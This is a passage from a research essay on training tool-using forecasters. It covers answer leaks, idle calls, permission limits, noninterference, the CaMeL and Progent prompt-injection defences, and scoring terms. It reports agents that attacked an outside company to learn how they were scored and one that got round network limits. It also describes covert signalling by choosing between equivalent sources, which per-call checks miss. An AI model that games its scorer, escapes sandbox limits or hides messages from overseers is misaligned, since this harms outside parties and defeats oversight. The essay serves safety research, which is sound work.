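The best measurements of answer leaks come from tests of general search agents, which answer factual questions instead of forecasting. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), researchers at the data company Scale AI tested such agents on three public benchmarks and checked which sources they retrieved. On about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, so the agents evidently could answer many of them without the site or find the answers elsewhere.

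Search can also find recorded answers on many other sites. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found stronger signs of leaks in older benchmarks, especially those built from medical exams, which exam-preparation sites and forums often repost. Newer benchmarks also leaked, through research papers, data-hosting sites and online discussions. Blocking one site therefore gives only a lower bound on how much leaks contribute.

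In 2026, Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In a multi-agent set-up, an improved detector flagged 11 cases in which the system had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 cases, of which only five stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

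Corrections this small hardly affect a benchmark ranking, but the same share of leaks could matter a great deal in training. The trained AlphaBet reader's score improved by 0.014, from 0.642 to 0.628, when it received the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's. A model that searched no better than before would produce the same improvement by finding the recorded answer on 2.2% of questions, if those questions were of average difficulty. That is less than the 3% in the Scale AI study, and the benchmark agents came across answers without being trained on those questions. GRPO would reinforce any search that led to the answer, so the share could grow during training.

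### Agents that went further than a search

Two incidents in 2026 involved much more capable agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company during a July evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September, the Press Trust of India carried OpenAI's report that an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its network access.

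METR's finding fits the description of a rewarded call, since an agent that knows how its scorer works can often get a higher score. It suggests that agents may seek such information even when doing so harms someone else. The chatbot query is harder to classify because, although the agent got around a restriction, it is unclear whether the chatbot's answer would have improved its score.

Neither system was a pure predictor. The agents had tasks to complete, and their tools could do far more than run a few web searches. A forecaster trained on a strictly proper rule would also have less reason to investigate its scorer, because its best report is the same under every such rule. Learning the formula therefore wouldn't help it, though access to the recorded outcomes would.

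## What agents trained only on final answers do with their tools

The rain forecaster has the same expected loss whether or not it emails a newspaper, so we need experiments to find out which it will do once trained. Roughly three things could happen to free calls: they could fade as training goes on, persist as a harmless habit whose side effects follow no pattern, or acquire a direction, meaning that their side effects consistently lean one way. A forecaster that nearly always chose the break-in over the public feed, when both return the same word, would show a direction.

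Several studies published in 2026 measure how useful tool calls are in models that zoom into images or run code. Training affects these models in much the same way as it affects forecasters.

### One reward for the whole trace

GRPO gives the same credit to every token (a word or part of one) that the model wrote in an attempt. The credit is positive if the attempt scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. A pointless email therefore gets the same credit as a useful search in the same attempt. Text returned by a tool gets no credit, because the model didn't write it.

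Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, write out the incentive for a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At any point in an attempt, the expected gain from calling a tool is

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call)

This is the value of a call, measured by accuracy instead of loss. It is zero for an idle call, so the positive and negative credits cancel on average.

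In a finite training run, the upward and downward pushes on an idle call usually don't cancel exactly. If the call gets 100 pushes of equal size, each as likely to go up as down, the typical imbalance is about 10 pushes in either direction. A call that happens to get more upward pushes appears in more attempts. Once it appears in all of them, GRPO has no attempt without the call to compare against, so almost nothing makes it less frequent. A call that disappears entirely is equally hard to bring back. Answer-only training could therefore leave some idle calls in nearly every attempt and eliminate others, purely by chance.

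According to Cui and colleagues, this luck matters most on questions where the model succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, but the tool doesn't affect which attempts succeed. Calls on these questions can gain credit just by occurring in the same attempts as good reasoning. On a question the model always gets right, every attempt has the same reward, so no call gets any credit.

### When calls get the blame

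*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that the total credit on tool calls can be negative even if most attempts succeed. Suppose three attempts each run one program and then answer correctly, while a fourth runs five programs and answers wrongly. Each program and each answer counts as one turn, so the correct attempts have six turns in total and the failed attempt also has six. The version of GRPO in this study averages rewards over turns, so the average reward is one half. It subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each call in a correct attempt a credit of +1 and each call in the failed one −1. If all the calls are equally long, the total credit on tool calls is 3 − 5 = −2.

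The total credit on tool calls is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones. In a 500-step run that trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to solve maths problems with Python, the total was negative in 80.8% of training batches. Retries were part of the reason, because they are more common in attempts that end in a wrong answer. In tests at the end of the run, the model made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time if its first program had failed, and 11.9% of the time if it had worked.

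A negative total need not reduce calling. A model stuck on a hard problem gets negative credit for calling again, but it would also get negative credit for giving up and answering wrongly. The two penalties cancel on average unless calling does worse than answering from the same point (Cui and colleagues' condition). In the 500-step run, the share of attempts with at least one call rose from an average of 67.8% in the first 200 steps to 72.1% afterwards.

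The calls also became less reliable, with the share of programs that ran successfully falling from 69.4% to 48.4% over the same two periods. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0% before falling to 26.6%. So an agent can keep calling tools after the calls have lost much of their usefulness, although calls that fail half the time and use up turns probably do some harm.

### A model that stopped calling

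In the same study, tool use nearly disappeared in a baseline that trained the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method called ReTool, using only final-answer rewards. Training accuracy rose while the model increasingly answered without tools. Over the first 100 steps, just 1.5% of its attempts ran any code. The prompt included an instruction that the model *must* run code at least once before answering, but the reward didn't check this, and the instruction had almost no effect.

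The calls here probably lowered the reward, so their decline isn't strong evidence that calls fade when they have no effect on it. Before any training, switching the model from ordinary prompts to prompts with the Python tool cut its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 21.0% to 5.5%. Trying to use the tool made this model more likely to get the answer wrong, and a final-answer reward discourages that.

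The comparison with the study's own method, TACA, is more informative. TACA adds extra credit for tool calls, and over the same 100 steps its model ran code in 75.8% of attempts. The two models had nearly the same training accuracy:

| First 100 training steps | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran code | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Correct attempts that ran code | 0.8% | 87.3% |
| Training accuracy | 49.2% | 48.1% |

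No one could have told from the training scores alone which model ran code. On the held-out benchmarks, TACA averaged 33.2% and ReTool 28.6%, so ReTool may have dropped tool calls that would have become useful with practice. TACA also changes other parts of training, so its tool calls may not explain the whole difference.

### Fewer broken answers, few extra repairs

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image-reading models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, through 1,600 training steps. Each model could crop part of an image and enlarge it before answering, and its reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training with this tool. At regular intervals, Ma and colleagues tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

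Comparing the two tests question by question made it possible to count the wrong answers that a tool call corrected and the right answers that a call made wrong. Answers that changed when the tool was available but unused were counted separately, since a tool description in the prompt can be distracting on its own.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before → after | Qwen3-VL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
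| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Wrong answers repaired, when the model called | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Right answers broken, when the model called | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

Most of the improvement appears even without the tool. The clearest change in tool use is that calls turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones. Repair rates barely changed, and their confidence intervals overlap. These rates are hard to compare because the questions a model still gets wrong become harder as it improves, so Ma and colleagues followed the questions each model failed at the start. Repairs on that fixed set increased, but not on the questions the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

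"Harm" in this study means lost accuracy, not a change in the world. Calls that turn right answers wrong lower the final-answer reward, so training on that reward ordinarily makes them less common. Their decline has little to do with calls that the reward does not constrain. The counts of repairs and breakages exclude idle calls, such as a zoom that leaves a right answer right.

Training also failed to teach some calls that would have helped. Ma and colleagues sampled 100 questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong without zooming, and judged that it should have zoomed for 82 of them. An agent may therefore not learn to make a call in training, even if making it would be rewarded.

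They also compared answer-only training with two variants. One removed the tool during training, and the other added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used it. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL hardly ever called it when it was available in later tests. The bonus made that model call the tool more often, both when it needed help and when it didn't. Qwen3-VL's tool use changed in similar ways in all three cases. Its earlier training with the tool seems to have mattered more than whether later training rewarded calls, gave no reward for them or made them impossible. This fits the idea that earlier training can determine tool use when a final-answer loss doesn't constrain it.

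### Measuring whether a call influenced the answer

Finding idle calls directly requires changing what a call returns and checking whether the answer changes. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for six existing models with crop tools in an audit called CauAudit, reported in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*.

A model called DeepEyes had the same accuracy, 83.3%, with and without its tool on the V* benchmark, which asks about small details in large images. On four other benchmarks the difference was at most 1.4 percentage points. Other models gained more from tool use, up to 21.3 points on one benchmark.

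In the next test, the models could call the tool, but each call returned a random crop from elsewhere in the same image. DeepEyes' accuracy on V* hardly changed, at 83.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, but that drop exaggerates how much it normally depends on its crops, because the model often detected that the crop didn't match its request and tried again, and 59.2% of its runs reached the limit on calls. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered some of the lost accuracy.

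The most fine-grained test replaces a single crop. Wang and colleagues stop the model just before a call and measure the gap between the probabilities it gives to the right multiple-choice option and the strongest wrong one. They measure this gap again after the real crop and, from the same starting point, after a random crop. The difference between the last two measurements is the influence of what the crop showed. On average, DeepEyes' real crops raised the gap by 0.412 and random crops raised it by 0.359, so most of the apparent benefit came from making a call at all and only 0.053 came from the crop's content.

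| Model, on V* | Calls with influence below 0.01 | Calls with influence above 0.1 | Accuracy gained from having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81% | 13% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 29% | 6.9 points |
| Mini-o3 | 29% | 34% | 5.5 points |

The influence columns don't measure whether a crop helped or hurt. Qwen3-VL-8B's tool clearly helps, yet most of its calls do nothing. In 64% of its calls, the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the model zoomed, so the crop had almost no room to help. When the gap was smaller, the model's crops raised it by 0.55 more than random crops did.

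A call with no measured influence isn't necessarily unconstrained by the final-answer loss. Removing the call also removes any effect of the act of calling, which the random crops suggest can be large. A call can also be worth making given what is known beforehand, even if it turns out to show nothing new. DeepEyes comes closest to the definition of an unconstrained call, since removing its tool left its accuracy almost unchanged even though it called the tool in about four-fifths of its runs on V*.

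Wang and colleagues suspect that answer-only training leads models to make tool calls that don't improve their accuracy. Correct runs get the same reward whether the crop was useful or useless, so training can't favor useful crops. They say that testing this hypothesis would require training runs that differ only in the reward. DeepEyes is a poor example of answer-only training because its developers gave a bonus to correct answers that used the tool, as Cui and colleagues note in their review of earlier methods. That bonus could easily explain why the model kept making calls that didn't improve its accuracy.

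### Which hypothesis the evidence supports

The best-supported possibility is that idle calls persist. Qwen3-VL-8B zooms both when it needs to and when it is nearly certain, possibly because "always zoom" is easier to learn than "zoom when unsure", and the extra crops rarely change its score. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a compatible finding about the internals of language models, where the surrounding set-up creates a default tendency to call a tool and the meaning of the request suppresses it. If a final-answer loss doesn't train a model to suppress idle calls, the default may remain. But Wang and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether idle calls became more or less common during training.

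The evidence for fading mostly concerns calls that put the model at some disadvantage. ReTool's model started out much worse with its tool, and the crops that disappeared in Ma and colleagues' study had been turning right answers into wrong ones. Afifi and colleagues' forecaster may have searched less because of its turn limit. Because of limits like this, almost every call in practice uses up space or turns that the model might need later. This puts some pressure on the model to shorten long, repetitive traces, but much less to drop a single short email, even though the email could have a far larger side effect.

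None of these experiments can show whether free calls acquire a direction. A crop changes nothing outside the model's context, and the Python programs were for doing maths, so the calls had no meaningful side effects in which a direction could appear. For the same reason, the experiments show a habit but don't show that it is harmless. The calls in the July attack that METR investigated did have serious side effects, but they look rewarded rather than free.

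A direction could plausibly develop in at least one way. Suppose the public feed is often down during training, so the forecaster learns to break into the relaying station. If the habit carries over to days when the feed works, the forecaster will keep breaking in even though doing so no longer lowers the loss. Qwen3-VL-8B's surplus crops look like a mild version of this, in which a call that helps on hard questions spreads to easy ones. It is still a guess that calls with serious side effects would spread in the same way.

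These agents are also scored differently from a predictor. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a call that moves a model from 97% to 99% confidence adds no reward, because the answer stays the same. A strictly proper scoring rule gives such a call value. For example, settling the question completely improves the expected log score of a forecaster at 97% by 0.135 nats. Some calls that are idle for an image-reading model would therefore be rewarded in a predictor, so the idle shares above probably overstate the share of a predictor's calls that would be idle. None of these studies offered a model two interchangeable tools, such as the feed and the relaying station.

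### An experiment with a logged side effect

The decisive experiment would train an agent only on its final answers and give it equally informative tools that differ only in a side effect. For the rain forecaster, researchers could provide two feeds that return the same word at the same speed. One feed would also post a message to a mock noticeboard inside the test environment, and this would be clear from its description. The researchers would log every post and train the forecaster only on the logarithmic score of its final probability.

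Two more tools would test idle calls. One posts a message and returns only "done", while the other returns "done" without posting anything. If the model stops using both, idle calls fade in general. If it stops using only the posting tool, its tool use is shifting in a particular direction, away from the side effect.

| Hypothesis | The two idle tools | The two feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Free calls fade | Use of both falls towards zero in nearly every run | No consistent shift towards either |
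| Free calls persist as habit | Use stays near its starting rate, or rises in some runs and falls in others | The choice follows a tool's name or place in the list, or drifts |
| Free calls acquire a direction | The posting tool gains or loses ground against the silent one in nearly every run | The choice shifts towards or away from posting, whichever name the posting feed has |

Small differences can break the tie. The calls should be equally long, since longer ones contain more tokens and so get a larger share of the credit. Half the runs should swap the feeds' names and positions, so that a preference for a name doesn't look like a preference for posting. Researchers should also compare the model's choices before and after training, because a pretrained model may already favour or avoid posting messages.

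Tools that return "done" might still change a forecast by giving the model another step, since even random crops changed DeepEyes' answers considerably. A method from Cui and colleagues could be adapted to check this. They take one point in an attempt, continue from it four times with a tool's result and four times without, and compare how often the answers are right. Running many more continuations and replacing accuracy with the logarithmic score would show whether these calls affect the forecast.

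A single training run would not be enough to distinguish random drift from a consistent tendency, because chance alone can push a free call to near-universal use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* used one random seed for its policy training, as is common for expensive runs, so it can't make this distinction. If drift were equally likely to go either way, at least 15 of 20 runs would move in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Twenty runs of a small model might therefore be enough to detect a strong tendency, though not a weak one.

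A second set of runs could test whether rewarding a tool call on some questions makes the forecaster prefer it on others. The researchers would take the silent feed offline for a fifth of the training questions, leaving the posting feed as the only source of information on those. If the forecaster then also chose the posting feed more often on the other four-fifths, the reward would have created a preference between calls that the loss does not constrain.

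Wang and colleagues propose matched runs that would complement this design by varying the reward while keeping the tools fixed. Parts of the method already exist, such as their swapped crops and Ma and colleagues' repeated tests during training. Choosing the model is probably harder. One with 1.5 billion parameters may barely register that a tool's description mentions a noticeboard, so finding no direction there would be weak evidence about a more capable model that understands what the message does.

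## Limiting which tools the predictor may call

A developer can remove the tools with the worst side effects without waiting for that experiment. If the rain forecaster has no route to a mail server, it can't email a newspaper, whatever it learned in training. But removing a tool may also remove evidence or computing power, which raises the loss. The practical problem is to block harmful calls without losing much accuracy.

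### Six levels of permission

Suppose the weather office starts with no tools and adds one kind at a time, always asking about tomorrow's rain.

A forecaster with no tools makes no calls that the loss could reward or leave unconstrained. The office can still paste the feed's reading into the question, as Turtel and colleagues did with news headlines, which gives the forecaster the same evidence it would get by reading the feed.

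A sealed code interpreter lets the forecaster correct its earlier arithmetic mistake. The interpreter can't reach the feed, the station or the sprinklers, but it uses processor time that somebody else may need. If the forecaster estimates the probability by simulation, going from 10,000 simulated days to 20,000 improves its expected Brier score by about 0.000008. The loss rewards this even if the longer run delays a flood warning on the same machine. Pointless programs, which the loss neither rewards nor penalizes, can cause the same delay. To prevent it, the office could reserve ten seconds of processor time for every question and release the answer only when the ten seconds are up, even if the forecaster finishes sooner.

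At the next level, the forecaster can read a fixed data store. The office's program copies the feed's reading into the store each afternoon, and looking up that reading is a rewarded call. The forecaster can't break into the neighbour's station, because it can read only what the office has put in the store. Repeated lookups carry no penalty and are harmless unless someone acts on the store's usage records. A read-only store can still leak answers, so for a question about last spring, the office must keep last spring's gauge readings out of the store.

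Live reading lets the forecaster send its own requests over the network. If it may contact any address, the break-in becomes possible again, and the loss rewards it if the station has its own sensors or the feed is down. A list of approved addresses blocks the break-in, but the server's operator still learns something from each permitted request. A forecaster that words its own search queries can put a message in one. Even with fixed wording, it could signal by choosing each day between the public feed and an approved mirror of it. Both sources return the same word, so the loss doesn't constrain the choice. Over 30 days, those choices could pick out one message from about a billion. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a security design for AI agents, counts sending information to an outside party as an external effect, like updating a record or making a payment.

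A forecaster that can call another model can act indirectly through that model's permissions. Suppose the forecaster can't access the network switch but can write to an office assistant that can. It could ask the assistant to make sure the gauge is wet tonight, and the assistant could turn on the sprinklers, which the forecaster has no permission to operate. One remedy is to let the called model use only the tools that its caller could use directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests security rules for delegation on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending messages and booking travel. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval.

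The last level is write access. With it, the forecaster could send the email to the newspaper, which the final-answer loss does not constrain, or run the sprinklers, which the loss rewards. It could also overwrite the archive.

| Highest permission | Rewarded calls added | Free calls added | Lowest expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | None | None | 0.611 |
| Sealed interpreter | Longer simulations, corrected arithmetic | Pointless programs | 0.611 |
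| Fixed data store | Looking up the feed's reading | Repeated lookups | 0.295 |
| Live reading, any address | Break-in at a station with its own sensors | Wording of queries, choice between equivalent sources | 0.161 |
| Other models | Whatever their tools allow | Requests unrelated to the forecast | 0 if they control the sprinklers |
| Writing | Sprinklers | Email to a newspaper | 0 |

The first two rows assume that the office doesn't paste the reading into the question.

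### Noninterference

In computer security, the ideal behind these measures is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models*, and it became a foundation for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. The research institute SRI explains it using security domains, which are parts of a system with different permissions. One domain is noninterfering with another if no action by the first can influence what the second later sees.

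For a predictor, the first domain contains the tool calls and the second contains everything outside the system. Write c for a sequence of calls, a for the released answer, and V(c, a) for everything that anyone outside can observe. The condition is

V(c, a) = V(c′, a) for any two call sequences c and c′

In words, once the answer is fixed, nothing else outside the predictor depends on which calls it made. The calls may still influence the answer, since that is their purpose. The original definition of noninterference makes no exception for this influence, but *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 SRI report, extended the theory to policies that let information pass only through particular channels.

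A predictor without tools meets the condition. A predictor with a sealed interpreter also meets it if every question gets the same reserved time, as does one with a private data store whose usage records stay private. Live reading usually only approximates the condition, because the server's operator sees the requests. The office could fix this by having a program read the feed and its mirror at the same time every day, whether or not the forecaster needs them. The forecaster would then be using a data store instead of reading live, and could make only the queries planned in advance. Calls to another model can meet the condition if that model has no tools and runs on reserved hardware. Writing can also meet it if neither the content nor the timing depends on the calls, as when a program emails the answer to the newspaper at six every evening.

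A list of forbidden calls can't guarantee noninterference. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". If the forecaster signals by choosing between the feed and its mirror, each request is legitimate on its own. The message is in how the choice changes from day to day, which a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect.

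Noninterference still permits answer leaks, because copying a recorded outcome from the data store affects nobody outside. The choice of what to look up can also still influence a reader, such as the farmer deciding whether to cover the hay, because evidence may change the answer.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Engineers have built working systems that restrict tool calls, mostly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one called CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL uses a "privileged" language model that sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns values such as a name or an address.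 An interpreter runs the plan and makes the calls.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in it, and then send the time of a meeting to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. A short function checks these labels before each call and can block a message to an address that came from the channel.

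The rain forecaster's plan might be to read the feed, extract "rain" or "dry" and calculate the probability. If someone added "start the sprinklers" to the feed's page, the sprinklers would stay off, because no step in the plan could start them. A plan can branch, for example by reading a second source only after certain results, but it can't contain open-ended loops.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program converts the plan into a finite-state model and tests whether every possible path follows certain rules, such as never disconnecting a computer without approval. The office could use the same method to confirm that no path reaches the network switch. The check assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

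### Progent checks each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. A policy lists rules about tool names and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The office's policy might allow the forecaster to run code and read from the feed's address, and nothing else. Progent would then block the break-in, the email and the sprinklers without anyone having to list them.

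A language model writes the policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the agent reads in an emailed to-do list that it must post a summary to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The policy has to widen to allow posting, then narrows to that one recipient once the agent has looked up the account name. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Progent applies narrower policies automatically and asks for approval of the others, which made up 6% of the changes in its AgentDojo tests. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every widening approved automatically.

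The Slack rule fixes the recipient but not the text of the message. A rule that permits any search query has the same gap. Shi, He and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires.

### How many tasks the restricted agents complete

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares both systems on harmless tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark. CaMeL allows 31.0% of the harmless runs and Progent allows 93.7%, though the share of runs allowed is not quite the share of tasks completed. On a larger set of harmless runs, Progent's figure falls to 69.2%. Progent's list of permitted recipients has to include or exclude each address, and the same address can be a legitimate recipient in one task and an attacker's target in another. *Agent-Sentry* presents a rival system, so its authors had less reason to get the best results from CaMeL and Progent. In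 their own AgentDojo tests, Shi, He and colleagues found that Progent left task completion roughly unchanged.

Three other studies measure task completion on AgentDojo under different restrictions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares strict rules about information flow with looser ones that track where data came from. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes a simple filter that uses a model to pick the relevant tools before the agent starts. Ma and Schmid test SecureClaw, which checks each external action before it happens and keeps sensitive data away from the agent.

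| Restriction | Measured by | Tasks completed | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools picked in advance | *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | 69.7% | 67.1%, no defence |
| Data-origin rules | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 62.5% | 83.7%, built-in defence only |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid | 60.8% | 70.1%, undefended GPT-4o mini |
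| Strict information-flow rules | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 33.2% | 83.7%, built-in defence only |

Other papers describe CaMeL more favorably than *Agent-Sentry* does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance "comparable". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in task performance as fairly modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The score of 31.0% suggests that the loss was large in *Agent-Sentry*'s set-up, but a better planner might well recover much of it.

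Choosing the tools in advance seems to reduce the number of completed tasks less than controlling how data may flow, although Shi, He and colleagues found that the same kind of filter did reduce it in their tests. None of these figures estimates how much accuracy a forecaster would lose. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change something, such as paying a bill, and some require it to follow instructions in a document. A forecaster has little need to follow instructions in what it reads, though it does need to follow up leads it finds there.

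### What transfers to a predictor that chooses its own calls

CaMeL and Progent both assume that the user's request is benign and that the danger comes from outside data. A predictor trained on a final-answer loss might make a harmful call with no attacker involved.

Blocking calls by default carries over well to a predictor, because it works regardless of why the predictor made the call. Labels that record where data came from carry over poorly, because Nikolaou and colleagues' version treats text written by the planning model as trusted, so a check for untrusted text would pass an email that the planner had composed. A predictor that wrote its own Progent policy could likewise permit itself to send an email. Progent also supports fixed, human-written policies that task-specific rules can't override, which would suit a predictor better.

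CaMeL's division of labour applies here if the predictor serves as the quarantined model. The predictor then has no tools and returns only a probability, while ordinary code or a person supplies the plan. This is close to the scaffold in Scientist AI. A wrong probability could still make the plan take the wrong branch, but the loss penalizes wrong probabilities.

SecureClaw's tests include the harder case of an entirely hostile agent. The agent can only propose external actions. A policy engine approves the exact request, and a separate executor, the only component that can carry it out, checks that the request hasn't changed since approval. If a forecaster got approval to write to one person, it couldn't use that approval to write to someone else. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted, so a forecaster could still choose freely among permitted calls.

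### Does choosing evidence require an agent?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that predictors that can't act will be less accurate and less useful than agents. On this view, much of intelligence consists of choosing what to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. An agent can always choose only to answer, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a predictor that can't act.

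A system can learn much more effectively when it chooses its own data. Suppose it must find, to within 0.001, the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a humidity sensor trips. It needs on the order of 1,000 examples if they fall at random points, but only about 10 if it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, as well as AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

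Critics of Scientist AI add that passive data can't reveal causes without further assumptions. Someone who only watches barometers fall before storms can't tell whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. Defenders answer that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain tomorrow whether or not it causes the rain. The criticism is stronger for questions about the effects of an action nobody has tried.

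Gwern argues that restrictions slow a system down. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. Developers who accept such limits may lose customers to those who don't.

But many of the choices on Gwern's list have no effects outside the computer. A predictor with only a sealed interpreter or a fixed data store can still focus on part of an input, decide when to stop computing and select training examples. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold, so the system can choose its evidence even though the Predictor can't.

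A short rule can sometimes capture the whole benefit of choosing when to take a reading. Suppose the farmer agrees to share readings from a station with its own sensors, but the office can afford them on only 34% of days. The second reading is worth 0.253 nats after the feed returns "rain" and 0.073 after "dry". Buying it on random days gains an average of 0.046 nats a day, while buying it only after "rain", which also happens on 34% of days, gains 0.086. Gwern is right that choosing what to look at matters, since it nearly doubles the gain here. But the scaffold can make the best possible choice with one line of code that an auditor can read. The rule reveals to the farmer what the feed returned, so it falls slightly short of noninterference.

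Comparing scores with and without tool limits can also exaggerate how much the limits reduce a predictor's forecasting ability. A forecaster that may call any tool can bring its loss to zero by running the sprinklers, which doesn't make it any better at forecasting the weather.

Written rules work less well for open-ended questions. A scaffold can compare five tools, but nobody can list in advance every useful query about whether a company will go bankrupt, and a good researcher often gets the next question from the page they just read. A trained model that chooses its own searches within a fixed store might keep much of the researcher's advantage. Ye and colleagues' forecaster worked this way, and most of its improvement in training came from better use of evidence, not better searches. This is only weak evidence against Gwern's argument, because the model already chose its own searches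 before training.

### A test of the lost capability

A fair test would give one base model the same questions under three arrangements. In the first, a written rule selects documents from a fixed store. In the second, the trained model selects them from the same store. In the third, the trained model can also use the live web. All three would allow the same number of calls and the same computing time. Using questions about future events would prevent answer leaks, provided the researchers refresh the store every day.

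The gap between the first two arrangements would measure the value of learned choice, and the gap between the last two would measure the value of wider access. Researchers could also swap the documents between readers, as Ye and colleagues did, to see whether a gap comes from finding evidence or using it. If the per-question difference in Brier score between two arrangements has a standard deviation of 0.1, 400 questions give a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect a gap somewhat larger than 0.01.

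If the written rule did about as well as the trained model on questions that need several linked searches, the scaffold reply would largely succeed. If the trained model did much better with the same store but live access added little, developers could let the predictor learn which searches to make and still keep it off the network. The strongest support for Gwern's position would be a clear advantage from live access that grew with more capable models.

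This test would not settle the economic argument, because a farmer might prefer an agent that covers the hay to a predictor that only gives the chance of rain, even if their forecasts are equally good.

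## Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Limits on tools restrict which calls the weather office's forecaster can make, but the forecaster still chooses among the permitted ones. The office can influence that choice by scoring the trace as well as the final probability. The simplest method adds a small fixed penalty for each call, and the most demanding has an overseer judge every step. Either can change which calls the forecaster makes without making its report less honest, provided the term added to the score has the right form.

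### When a penalty changes the report

Write c(t) for a penalty that depends only on the trace t. The expected loss becomes

Σₜ P(t | x) · (E[S(q, Y) | x, t] + c(t))

Since c(t) doesn't involve q, the posterior is still the only best report after each trace, and the expected loss with honest reports is

Σₜ P(t | x) · (G(P(Y = 1 | x, t)) + c(t))

so a call pays off only if it lowers the expected uncertainty by more than it adds to the penalty. The report also stays honest if the office multiplies the score by a positive factor that depends only on the trace, such as a 10% surcharge per call, because scaling doesn't move the minimum.

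A penalty that also depends on the report can make a dishonest report optimal. Suppose the office dislikes false alarms and adds 0.1q to the Brier score. If the true probability is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + 0.1q, which is lowest at q = p − 0.05. After the feed returns "rain", the forecaster scores best by reporting 0.744 instead of 0.794. After "dry", it reports 0, because subtracting 0.05 from its honest 0.045 would give a negative probability.

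A human grader can do the same thing by accident. Suppose a reviewer awards 0.02 to any report that seems to follow from the evidence. The reviewer makes the same arithmetic mistake the forecaster made earlier, and so expects 0.9 after "rain". A report that is off by d raises the expected Brier score by only d². Moving from 0.794 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.011 but earns 0.02, so the forecaster does best by copying the reviewer's mistake. Hiding the final number from the reviewer helps only if the office also hides the forecaster's written reasoning, which may contain a draft of that number.

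Some terms that depend on the report are harmless. One example is Ma and colleagues' bonus for correct answers that used the tool, if "correct" means that the forecast fell on the right side of one half. The bonus is then zero-one loss with the sign flipped, which is a proper scoring rule, and adding a proper rule to a strictly proper one keeps the sum strictly proper.

### Pricing the rain forecaster's calls

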